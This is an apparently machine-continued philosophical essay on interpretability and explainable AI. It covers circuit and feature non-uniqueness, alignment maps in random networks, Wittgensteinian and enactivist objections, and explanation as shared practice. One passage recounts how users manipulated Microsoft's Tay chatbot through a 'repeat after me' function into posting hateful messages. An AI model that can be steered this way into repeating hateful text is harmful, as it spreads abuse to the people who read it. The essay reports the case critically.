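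In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Smith named a related mistake, the inscription error. People commit it when they impose on a system their own assumptions about what exists and then read those assumptions back off it, "as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery or theoretical result". What they report may still be true. Mattioli and colleagues mention HINT, a method that uses human annotations of images to adjust a model so that its saliency maps resemble human ones. The adjusted model may well respond to the parts of an image that people consider important, but a researcher who announced this as a finding would only be reporting what the developers had put there.

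Smith accepts that nobody can study anything without first using some categories to divide it into objects. Bringing categories to a network therefore can't be what is wrong with researchers' explanations. The damaging charge is that they would have found those categories whatever the network was like, and researchers can test this.

### Rabbits, wolves and snow

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The natural translation is "rabbit", but Quine pointed out that the word might instead apply to undetached parts of a rabbit, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so pointing can't distinguish the three. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but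 first he would have to translate "the same", and he could translate it to suit any of his hypotheses. Quine concluded that no fact settles which hypothesis is right, a thesis philosophers call the inscrutability of reference.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies the idea to the classifier that mistook snow for wolves. During training, the classifier was in the linguist's position. It received photographs labelled "wolf", and little in them indicated whether the word meant the animal or the snow around it. Demichelis thinks researchers are in the same position when they try to work out what a network's states refer to. Following Wittgenstein, he also holds that no set of rules determines how we apply a word. He concludes that we can hope only for partial interpretations of such systems, and that we will learn more from their results than from their mechanisms.

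The wolf case is easier than Quine's, however, because wolves and snow can occur separately. A photograph of a wolf on grass would show which of them the classifier responds to.

The small lending network is a closer match. Its neuron h2 is above zero when an applicant's debt exceeds 2. We could label it "debt above 2" or "amount by which the applicant has overrun a debt allowance of 2". No application could fit one label without fitting the other, so no experiment could show which is correct. For the same reason, the choice doesn't affect any output or what the applicant should do next, but it does affect whether h2 could be a reason like a person's. A loan officer who hadn't done the subtraction could believe that a debt was above 2 and still doubt that it had overrun the allowance. The network has one number for both, so researchers can't find content in it as fine-grained as the officer's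 belief.

### The lending network described twice

Some redescriptions also change the account of what mattered. The network computes

score = h1 − 2·h2

Now let u = h1 − h2 and v = h2. Then

score = u − v

Both descriptions give each applicant the same score. For the refused applicant, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so u and v are both 1 and the score is 0. We could call u her "safety margin", while v is still her excess debt. Her excess debt lowers her score by two points in the original description but by one point in the new one.

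Comparing her with the same applicant at a debt of 2 makes the disagreement clearer. In the original description, two of the three points between their scores come through h2. In the new description, u rises from 1 to 3 and v falls from 1 to 0, so two points come through the safety margin and one through the excess debt.

Interventions don't obviously settle the matter. An engineer who set h2 to 0 turned the refusal into a loan, but she can do the same by setting v to 0 and keeping u at 1, which raises the score to 1. Each description correctly predicts the results of interventions in its own terms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states more generally that if we change the coordinates used to describe a state, and adjust the functions that use that state accordingly, we get a different circuit that is just as faithful to the network.

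There is a good reply in this case. The operation "max(0, …)" acts on h1 and on h2 separately, and no step of the network computes u. To write u in terms of the inputs, we have to bring the two neurons back:

u = max(0, income − debt) − max(0, debt − 2)

To set v to 0 while keeping u at 1, the engineer must overwrite two stored numbers, changing h1 from 2 to 1 and h2 from 1 to 0. So h1 and h2 have a special status because of the network's arithmetic, regardless of what anyone finds convenient. Researchers call coordinates with this status a privileged basis.

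This reply has limits. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and no such operation acts on the separate numbers in that total. Researchers therefore have much more freedom in how they divide it up, and many of the features they report come from the residual stream. Even in the lending network, the arithmetic justifies treating h2 as a unit but not giving it any particular label.

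### How many circuits explain one behaviour?

In this research, a circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for a good circuit explanation pick out just one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

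Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or we can check whether either input is 1 while the other is 0. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons, including some for each algorithm. In every match, intervening on the neurons had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. A researcher who had tried only one of the algorithms would have reported a complete success.

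The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use their neurons for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

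These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and a circuit qualifies if it *could* compute XOR on its own, whatever its role in the intact network. Still, the two algorithms are different accounts of how the network gets its answer, and the tests could not distinguish between them.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour in large models too. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that some very different ones must produce almost the same output. The remaining difference doesn't change the model's answer as long as that answer scores far enough above the alternatives.

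Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured this in real language models. An essay from Goodfire had described a riddle about *The Lion King* that a Qwen model answers with "Scar". When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the intermediate step. Yavuz studied groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. When he copied the neurons' activations from a question whose answer was "Simba" into the Lion King riddle, the models preferred "Simba" to "Scar". The same procedure worked for 28 of the 32 riddles he tried across the models, and it never worked with random neurons. In 17 of those 28 cases, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each produce the change.

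So an explanation that cites "these 12 neurons" can be true while another that cites different neurons is also true. This doesn't yet support Pafla and colleagues, because both sets of neurons may carry the same intermediate answer, and researchers who disagree about where a network computes something can still agree about what it computes. When four copies replaced h2 in the lending network, the excess debt could be found in four places, but the explanation in terms of excess debt stayed the same.

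In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether structurally different circuits do different things. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided words and word fragments into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five language models. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, so a researcher who compared only their structure might have concluded that models handle rare words by a special mechanism. But connections that the search had found only for one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

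They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another. This time the tests showed that the circuits worked differently.

The phantom mechanism is an example of an inscription error that researchers avoided by testing each circuit in every condition. But they can't assume that such a test will always be reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits resulting from different but defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable.

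### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. For example, one such automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock that we observe for four minutes is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since its temperature and its atoms keep changing. We can therefore use "A" for the state it is in during the first or third minute, and "B" for the state it is in during the second or fourth. The rock then goes from A to B to A to B, as the automaton does. If running a program takes nothing more than this, we explain nothing by saying that a brain or a computer runs one.

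Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a program only if it would also have followed the program's rules from states it never entered. Putnam's labels cover only the states that the rock actually passed through, so they don't determine what would follow from any other state. Chalmers saw that this requirement wasn't enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial could meet it for simple automata. He therefore also required the automaton's state to have many parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts to affect one another as the automaton's rules require. Very few objects meet that condition for any given complex program.

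Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something like Putnam's claim for neural networks. Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. They find these interventions with an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new variables, some of which represent variables in the algorithm. They change one of these, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its computation. Sutter and colleagues showed that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, then under certain assumptions any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task.

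The proof assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that every possible output can be produced by some activation. A complicated enough map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's output, and select an activation that produces it. Researchers would then credit the network with a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments that went beyond the theorem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm for this task checks the order of the names and chooses the person who isn't giving. They trained alignment maps on language models with random weights, so the models couldn't do the task. With flexible enough maps, the algorithm's predictions about interventions were correct 100% of the time.

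Chalmers's first requirement doesn't exclude these matches, because they cover what would happen under interventions. His requirement of separate parts would exclude them if each of the algorithm's variables had to correspond to its own group of neurons. But if networks spread each concept over many neurons, so strict a requirement would also exclude most of what interpretability researchers look for.

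A compromise is to allow only linear maps, in which each variable is a weighted sum of activations. In the experiments with names, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability during training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but couldn't justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes did better than the model. The restriction is therefore an assumption that researchers bring to the network, much like the scaffolds Pafla and colleagues describe. Unlike an inscription, though, it makes failure possible, because a linear search may find nothing.

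### Features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders seem less open to the objection that researchers supply the categories, because nobody chooses the concepts in advance. Researchers label the features afterwards, often using another language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this procedure gives different results for a trained network and an untrained one.

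They used language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made versions of each by replacing the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of every version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

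The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in small models. In a control version that gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance. The procedure can therefore fail, but random weights aren't enough to make it fail. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can find features for single words.

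The labels for such features can be badly wrong. One feature of a random network was active on "Stark" in the place name Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark, the comic-book hero. A language model automatically described the feature as representing people or entities that have authority over something. The network had learned nothing, so this concept came from the language model.

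Heap and colleagues don't conclude that features in trained models are illusions. They also measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract concepts, but in random models they did not. An average score for label quality doesn't show this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models intact and made the autoencoders partly random, by fixing some of their components at random values or keeping them close to their starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of whether changing features could edit a particular fact in the model, compared with 0.72. In another experiment, the researchers built artificial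 activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. When the features differed realistically in how often they occurred, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of them, even though these autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

The editing result is the most troubling of these, because interventions are supposed to protect researchers from reading too much into a label. A successful edit shows that the activations carry information about the fact and that the model uses it, but not that the autoencoder divided the activations as the model does, since edits worked just as well with a division that started out random.

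Yavuz found a similar gap with questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so a researcher could easily have labelled the group "knowledge of capitals". But when Yavuz gave the same neurons the values they had taken on *other* capital questions, almost nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about Paris in particular. By contrast, the California features did change the answer to the Dallas sentence.

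### Real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real, and not just imagined by the observer, if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item. People can use such a description to predict, even if it gets some details wrong.

One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Certain groups of five squares, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. The rule applies only to single squares, but someone who has noticed the gliders can predict at a glance what would otherwise take a very long calculation. People invented the word "glider" and chose to group those squares, but they did not create the pattern, because under most other rules those five squares would not travel.

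The Othello network is a comparable case. Linear probes read its board much better with the categories "mine" and "yours" than with "black" and "white". People supplied both pairs of categories, so the probes cannot merely have been returning what people put into them. This result depended on using linear probes, because more flexible probes had read black and white almost perfectly.

Dennett's standard also explains what is wrong with the matches that Sutter and colleagues found in random networks. The alignment map is itself a neural network, so including it makes the description longer. Such maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but a learned map did badly when the researchers tested it on names absent from its training. The feature for "Stark" contains a real pattern, but the short description that predicts it is "the letters S-t-a-r-k". Describing it as a feature for authority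 would lead to wrong predictions on a text about kings.

Méloux and colleagues consider a similarly practical view that explanations only need to predict a network's behaviour or help people control it. We could then accept several explanations at once, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions. Dennett allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data and both be right.

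This tolerance is a problem when someone needs to know the *main* reason for a decision. The description of the lending network in terms of h1 and h2 and the one in terms of u and v are both short and both predict every score, but they give different answers about whether the excess debt accounted for most of the refused applicant's shortfall. In that case, researchers can settle the question by looking at the network's arithmetic. They often can't do this in a large model, but they could at least report which other descriptions they tried and whether the main factor stayed the same. A lender that files only the most convenient description may mislead the regulator even if that description is true.

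A pattern can be real and unique without being the system's own concept. Gliders in the Game of Life are real, and people use them to make predictions, but nothing in the game has the concept of a glider. So researchers can show that they didn't invent their categories and still be wrong to say that a model "has the concept of Texas". To support that claim, they would need to show that the same internal state also guides the model when it names a state that borders Texas, corrects a false statement about Houston or plans a drive to El Paso. The Dallas experiments tested the model only on naming the capital.

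## The objection that what needs explaining is not inside the system

Pafla and colleagues think that even if researchers passed every test of this kind and could list a model's internal states in the model's own terms, the list would still not explain the model's answers. In their view, the things people want explained arise from what people do together, with particular tools in a particular place, so nobody could find them by reading activations. This objection goes deeper than the one about inscription errors. Better methods might stop researchers from projecting their categories onto a network, but if Pafla and colleagues are right, those methods still couldn't find what people want explained, because it isn't in the network.

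### The hammer, the wave and the queue

Pafla and colleagues hold that no arrangement of matter is enough to make something a hammer. Someone describing a hammer might mention its wooden handle, though it would still be a hammer with a plastic one, and would probably leave out a scratch on its head. The object is a hammer to people who can grip and swing it and who have watched others drive nails. The psychologist James Gibson called possibilities for action, such as gripping and swinging, affordances. Even the parts that an object seems to have depend on what someone is doing. A carpenter at work hardly notices her hammer, but if the head comes loose, she starts to see the head and the handle as separate parts.

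Their next example is the wave that travels round a stadium as spectators stand up and sit down. The spectators' movements make up the wave, and the approaching wave shows each spectator when to stand. A photograph can't capture the wave, because it shows only some people standing and others sitting. The wave depends on the spectators' timing and their view of their neighbours, but not on their clothes or the game on the pitch. Pafla and colleagues conclude that people produce a context by coordinating with one another. A developer therefore can't supply a language model with the context just by giving it more text about the situation.

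In the last example, Kai takes ticket 18 at a clinic and sits down. The screen calls 7 and 9, then 31, 27 and 44, and patients start to argue at the desk or hover near the entrance. An AI assistant announces a "triage override" and lists factors such as stronger symptoms and higher risk, but the arguing continues. Then Mae, the senior clerk, tells everyone that there has been a bus accident and that ticket order will resume after two more emergencies. She points out a banner that will appear whenever an emergency goes first and will show which ticket comes next. The screen calls 10, and people sit down again. Without revealing anything about the assistant's internal states, Mae has restored the queue, which exists only while people wait their turn and expect others to do the same.

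Pafla and colleagues don't set out their argument in steps, but it seems to go like this:

1. What a thing is, for the people who deal with it, depends on what they can do with it in a practice they share. (The hammer)
2. Some things consist of nothing but such activity as it unfolds over time. (The wave)
3. When people ask for an explanation of an AI system's output, what they want explained is a thing of that kind. (The queue)
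4. An explanation must deal with whatever makes up the thing it explains.
5. A model's internal states do not make up the activity.
6. So even a complete and correct description of those states would miss what people want explained.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the queue example supports that premise less well than it first appears to. The patients want order restored, but they also want to know why the screen called 31 before 18. Pafla and colleagues point out that triage, a bug, favouritism or a change of policy could each produce the same sequence of numbers, and that no list of internal features determines which interpretation people should act on. But a bug and favouritism would produce the numbers in different ways, so someone who inspected the software might well be able to tell which had occurred.

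Now suppose that Mae is sincere but wrong. There was a bus accident, but the software called 31, 27 and 44 because those patients had better insurance. Her announcement would calm the room just as well, but it would be false. The practice has some protection against this, since patients would notice if the screen kept jumping ahead after ticket 10. But they would not notice if the software moved one well-insured patient forward every hour and displayed the banner each time. Someone would have to examine the software or its records to find that out.

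Pafla and colleagues also consider the reply that the assistant merely lacked information, and could have said what Mae said if it had had a video feed of the waiting room and news of the accident. They accept that this information might have restored the queue, but only because it would have let the assistant take part in organising the room.

### Causing something and being part of it

The argument draws on enactivism, the view that minds consist in a creature's continuing engagement with its surroundings, not in models of the world inside its head. A standard example is a baseball fielder chasing a high ball. He can reach the right place without calculating where the ball will land, by watching it and adjusting his running so that it stays in a certain relation to him. Jurgens and Kirchhoff (2019), in *Enactive social cognition*, apply the view to how people understand one another. They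 argue that meeting and responding to other people is part of social understanding, whereas the traditional account, they say, gives it only a basic causal role.

The best-known objection to claims of this kind is that they confuse what causes thinking with what thinking consists of. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They are arguing against Andy Clark's theory of the extended mind, which is related to enactivism but distinct from it. According to Clark, a notebook can be part of someone's memory if he always has it with him, trusts it and can easily consult it. Adams and Aizawa answer that two things can be closely connected without one being part of the other. For example, a nerve makes a muscle contract, but the nerve is not part of the muscle. Pafla and colleagues face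 the same question about premise 3. A waiting room full of patients may influence what an AI system does, and what people make of it, without being part of what the system did.

The objection assumes that causing and constituting are different relations. Philosophers usually explain constitution with objects like Michelangelo's *David*. The marble constitutes the statue because the two occupy the same place and have the same parts at the same time, whereas the sculptor's blows caused the statue and came before it.

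Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2024), in *Diachronic Constitution*, reply that this model doesn't fit things that consist of processes. Suppose a loud bang makes everyone in a city square run. The individuals' movements produce the crowd's movement, and the crowd's direction continuously affects where each person runs. The crowd's movement occupies the same place and time as the individuals' movements, so it is not a separate, later event. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein conclude that constitution in such systems is a kind of causation that runs in both directions and takes time. An enactivist can then accept that the surroundings cause thinking and still hold that they are part of it.

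This is a good reply for crowds and stadium waves, but it doesn't support premise 5. A spectator's eyes and muscles are inside her, but they are also part of the interaction that makes up the wave. If a chat system is coupled to its users in the same way, so that each reply changes what they type and what they type changes the next reply, then its activations are part of the process too. Describing them would describe part of the activity, although it would leave out a great deal. If the system isn't coupled to its users, its output is a separate event that happens before people respond to it, and an explanation of that event can be limited to the system. Internal states don't fall outside what needs explaining in either case.

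Enactivists also allow that interaction can play other roles. De Jaegher, di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish interaction that forms the context of social understanding, interaction that makes it possible, and interaction that is part of it. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, finds problems with this classification and proposes an account in terms of mechanisms instead. *Causal versus constitutivo* (2018) concludes that nobody can settle the dispute, because the two sides lack basic agreement about its terms. If so, premises 2 and 5 are weak support for a conclusion about how to explain software.

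Adams and Aizawa's account also may not support the view that AI systems have reasons inside them. They hold that thinking requires states whose content doesn't come from social convention, unlike the content of a stop sign. They argue that brain states meet this requirement partly because people can't pick out a particular brain state and agree on what it will mean. But people can do that with a state of an artificial network, as the engineer did when she labelled h2 "excessive debt". This doesn't show that all of a network's content is conventional, but it does mean that this argument for non-conventional content doesn't carry over from brains to networks.

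### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy offers another way to conclude that reasons are not hidden inside, without a theory of constitution. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box. People might have quite different things in their boxes, and some boxes might be empty, yet the word could still have a use in their language. If so, its meaning could not depend on what was in the boxes. Wittgenstein's immediate subject was pain. He accepted that people feel pain but denied that the word gets its meaning by naming a private object.

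The argument from privacy doesn't apply to a neural network, because a developer can print every activation. But Wittgenstein's more general remark that "an 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria" does apply. If a pupil says he understands how to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, we judge whether he does by how he continues it. A picture or formula may have come into his mind, but he could have had the same one and continued the series wrongly. Likewise, someone who found a state in a network and called it "understanding the series" would have to justify the name by what the network does.

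This part of the objection is compatible with looking inside the system. The swap that changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" gave researchers an outward criterion for the label "Texas". But they can't discover by inspection alone what deserves to be called a belief or a reason.

In *Zettel*, published after his death, Wittgenstein went much further and suggested that nothing in the brain need correspond to a thought. He compared this to seeds that always grow into the kind of plant they came from, although nothing in a seed's structure corresponds to that kind, so that one could predict the plant only by knowing the seed's history. He left open whether brains work this way, but the outputs of artificial networks do not, because two networks with the same weights respond identically to the same input, whatever their histories. The seeds are a better comparison for content,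 since history and surroundings alone made the lender's network about debt and the flood office's about rain.

Ian Ground applies Wittgenstein to opaque AI systems in *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts* (2025), a chapter of *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence, Volume I*. He contrasts two kinds of system that might refuse someone a credit card. In a traditional program, some variable stands for a fact about the applicant, and a person could in principle work through the same inferences by hand. Ground is more concerned with convolutional networks, which developers often use to classify images. We can describe how such a network works, including its weights and training, but he argues that for some senses of "why" there is no answer to why it gave a particular result, so better instruments won't reveal one. He thinks Wittgensteinians should be "intensely relaxed" about this. If our talk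 of people's reasons never depended on finding an item inside them, we lose nothing by not finding one in a machine.

That may be a sound attitude to motivating reasons, but the contrast between the two kinds of system is less sharp than Ground's argument requires. The small lending network is a neural network, and h2 stands for a fact about the applicant as clearly as a variable in a traditional program does. Cammarata's improved version of InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, and its last layer is easy to interpret. A person still couldn't work through the network's millions of steps by hand. But researchers have to investigate whether a network contains states that stand for facts about its subject, and the answer may differ from one network to the next.

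An applicant should also be concerned, because even if she does not care whether the network had a reason in the full sense, she does care whether it used her postcode.

### Ghosts in the machine

In *The New Ghosts in the Machine*, Brooker, Dutton and Mair (2019) combine Wittgenstein with ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people organise their everyday activities. They accept that people can ask "Why's it doing that now?" about a computer, just as drivers can talk about their cars without discussing combustion, but they object when philosophers treat such talk as a description of something inside the machine. They think algorithms can count as "intelligent" only in limited ways, within the practical activities in which people build and use them. Stripping away those activities to find what AI really is would, they say, be like removing the walls of a house to see what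 holds up the roof, a phrase they take from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel.

One of their cases is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay adapted its messages to what people wrote to it. Hostile users organised to feed it racist and misogynist phrases, and exploited a function that made it repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Within 16 hours it had sent nearly 100,000 messages, more and more of them hateful, and Microsoft shut it down. According to Brooker and colleagues, these users were experimenting on an algorithm to find out which inputs would come back as outputs, rather than having a conversation with Tay.

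Saying that Tay had become a racist would be a poor explanation and would distract from Microsoft's failure to filter what Tay learned. But the users succeeded because they had worked out from the outside how Tay stored and reused phrases, which is a fact about its mechanism. Brooker and colleagues themselves describe the users as forcing Tay to display some of its inner workings.

Another of their cases separates the practice from the mechanism more clearly. A company had built a program to find news articles for business users. It searched for keywords, then used a trained classifier to reject articles in which those words meant something irrelevant. The data scientists had been satisfied with its performance, but the users complained. What counted as "relevant" depended on the users' work, and no one could have learned it by inspecting the classifier. Still, the team set out to fix the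 problem by building a better set of training examples and adding new features, because those affected which articles the classifier let through.

### What people presume when they say that someone believes something

Discourse analysis, which studies what people do with words when they talk, suggests a further reason to doubt that beliefs are items inside a system. A teacher who says that a child knows how to count presumes that the child's correct answer belongs with many other things the child would do, too many to list, such as handing over four pebbles when asked or noticing that someone has skipped a number. She isn't reporting an event in the child's head. If the child fails at one of these tasks, anyone who still wants to say that the child can count has to explain the failure, perhaps by pointing out that the task was too long. Sometimes the teacher can be certain that the child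 knows how to count, because nothing else could account for what the child did.

On this argument, we can't have such certainty about systems that learned from examples. The wolf classifier's successes, for instance, had another explanation, the snow. Developers could make the lending network print "I believe that you owe too much", but the sentence would presume abilities that the network doesn't have, such as advising the applicant's sister or recognising a debt described in a letter. The statement would therefore be empty, even if it accurately matched an internal state. We can harmlessly say that an alarm clock knows when to ring, because nobody expects it to do anything else.

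The argument is convincing for the lending network, but its supporters extend it to all current AI, arguing that machines don't take part in human forms of life. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* starts from a similar observation but reaches a more favourable view of language models. When we say that a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming believes eating meat is wrong, we are describing a lasting pattern in what he does, not a particular episode in his mind. A language model can also show a stable pattern, so beliefs and desires are more plausible to attribute to it than most other mental states.

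How broad a model's dispositions are is a factual question, and the answer can differ from one belief to another. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model had some of the dispositions of someone with that belief but lacked others. If speaking of belief already presumes a broad pattern of dispositions, that is a reason to run more tests before using the word, not to call every use of it meaningless.

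Internal states are still relevant, because a model's dispositions depend on its weights and testers can only try a small sample of inputs. If someone found that the same internal state contributed to all of a model's successes, and that it didn't depend on an accidental cue like the snow, she would have evidence about cases nobody had tried. She would be ruling out other explanations of the behaviour, which is what people have to do according to the discourse-analytic argument.

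### Changing the weights and changing the practice

A sampling procedure usually uses a random number to pick each word from a language model's scores. If we fix the prompt, the weights and the random numbers, and the hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time, we get the same text no matter who reads it or what they do with it. Human practices shaped the training data and shape the prompt, but they can affect the text only through routes like these.

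With the lending network, we can vary the weights and the practice separately. If an engineer changes the weight on h2 from −2 to −1, the refused applicant's score rises from 0 to 1 and she gets her loan, although the bank's staff, rules and customers stay the same.

Suppose the engineer restores the original weight, and the bank instead decides to send applications that score below 1 to a loan officer for review. The network still computes 0 in the same way, but the bank no longer refuses anyone a loan because of that score.

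"Why did the system refuse me?" therefore contains two questions. We need the applicant's figures and the network's computation to explain why the score was 0. We need the bank's rules and its power to decide whether to lend to explain why a score of 0 amounted to a refusal. Pafla and colleagues are right about the second question, but their objection doesn't apply to the first. Similarly, a disc of metal is a coin only because of what people do with it, but a vending machine may reject it because it is worn and too light.

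Defenders of the objection could answer that nobody wants a bare number or string of letters explained. "Austin" is an answer about a state capital only because people use the name for a city. That is true, but when researchers changed the model's activations and got "Sacramento", people's use of both names stayed the same. That use makes either word an answer, but something inside the model determined which answer it gave.

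Pafla and colleagues could accept all this without contradicting their more cautious passages. They say they don't reject XAI as a whole and that many of its methods work for bounded tasks and for experts. They limit their practical criticism to open-ended chat systems that give users no reliable way to see how a change in the input would affect the answer. They even describe the graphs from circuit tracing as representative of the model's internal computations.

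But they also present their point as one about what exists, separate from the usual calls for transparency, and conclude that internal explanations "ultimately miss" what people want explained. They suggest that in some cases there may be no explanation to find beyond the meaning people make in practice. If this covers how an output came about, it conflicts with their own description of the graphs. A graph that correctly represents part of a computation explains part of how the output came about, whether or not it is useful in a setting such as a waiting room.

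Their remark about causal models is easier to defend. Before calculating what would have happened if some factor had been different, someone has to decide which factors and alternatives to consider, and people often disagree about that. The patients in the clinic were arguing partly about whether ticket numbers still mattered. So people's practices help determine which question an investigator should answer, but not what the answer is. Mae could have settled everyone's expectations without knowing why the screen had called 31.

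The objection is strongest against claims about a system's *reasons*. As Anscombe's example of Smith's plank showed, what someone does is intentional only under some descriptions. When the lending network outputs 0 in the bank, that output is also a refusal. In the flood office, the same weights and activations produce a 0 that is a warning. Nothing in the network distinguishes refusing from warning, so no internal state of it could be its reason for *refusing*, even though h2 helps to explain the 0. A language model that writes the bank's letters is a harder case, because researchers might well find states in it that differ between refusing a loan and warning of a flood, using the same methods they used to find Texas. But a letter from the model refuses a loan only if the bank has authorised the model to do so, and the model's activations don't contain that authority.

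## Explanation as something people achieve together

Even if a bank's engineers knew exactly how their network computed every score, an applicant could read their report and still not know what to do next. The bank's staff could also still disagree about whether a particular score was a mistake. The practice account starts from this problem. On this account, people explain a system by becoming able to check, discuss and correct it together. The account includes both objections to looking inside the system and a theory of what people need to understand it well enough to work with it.

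### How people find out what a machine does

In 1987 Lucy Suchman used a study of people using photocopiers to argue that people decide what to do next from whatever the situation offers, and that a plan is only one of the things they draw on. Her argument challenged designers of office software, who had long assumed that people at work follow a plan and that an interface only had to lead them through the steps.

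In *Where The Action Is*, Dourish (2001) developed this approach into a theory of embodied interaction. Dourish's essay *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing* uses "embodiment" to mean taking part in the world in real time. A conversation is embodied in this sense because its order comes from what the speakers do from moment to moment. Work at an ordinary desktop computer is embodied too, as Dourish pointed out in *Where the Action Was, Wasn't, Should Have Been, and Might Yet Be* to correct readers who had taken the theory to be about devices that people can touch and move around.

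According to Dourish, a technology gets its meaning from how people use it, and designers can influence that meaning but not control it. For example, clinic staff might start typing "X" in the middle-name field to mark patients who need an interpreter. The field would then mean something no designer intended, and new staff would have to learn it from their colleagues. If meaning arises this way, designers can't build a finished explanation into a product, and can at most give people reliable ways to find things out.

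In the same example, the software will still treat "X" as a name however the staff use the field. If it prints middle names on letters, some patients will get letters with an X in their names. The staff gave the field its new meaning, but they need to know something about the program to understand why this happens.

### A rule that nurses can work with

Pafla and colleagues turn Dourish's idea into a criterion. A system is explainable to the extent that it offers affordances, things people can do with it, that let them probe its behaviour, coordinate around it and repair it when it goes wrong. Their example is an urgent-care clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic uses this rule:

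score = 1·(abnormal ECG) + 1·(elevated troponin) + 0.5·(age over 65) − 1·(clear non-cardiac cause)

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each item in brackets is 1 if it is true of the patient and 0 if not. The clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores 2 or more.

Priya, a nurse, enters the details of a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG and no clear non-cardiac cause. The troponin result hasn't arrived, so she enters 0 for it. The score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is below the threshold. When the laboratory reports elevated troponin, she changes the 0 to 1, the score rises to 2.5, and the patient goes on the fast track. Dana, the physician, asks why, and Priya answers that the ECG was abnormal and the troponin was elevated.

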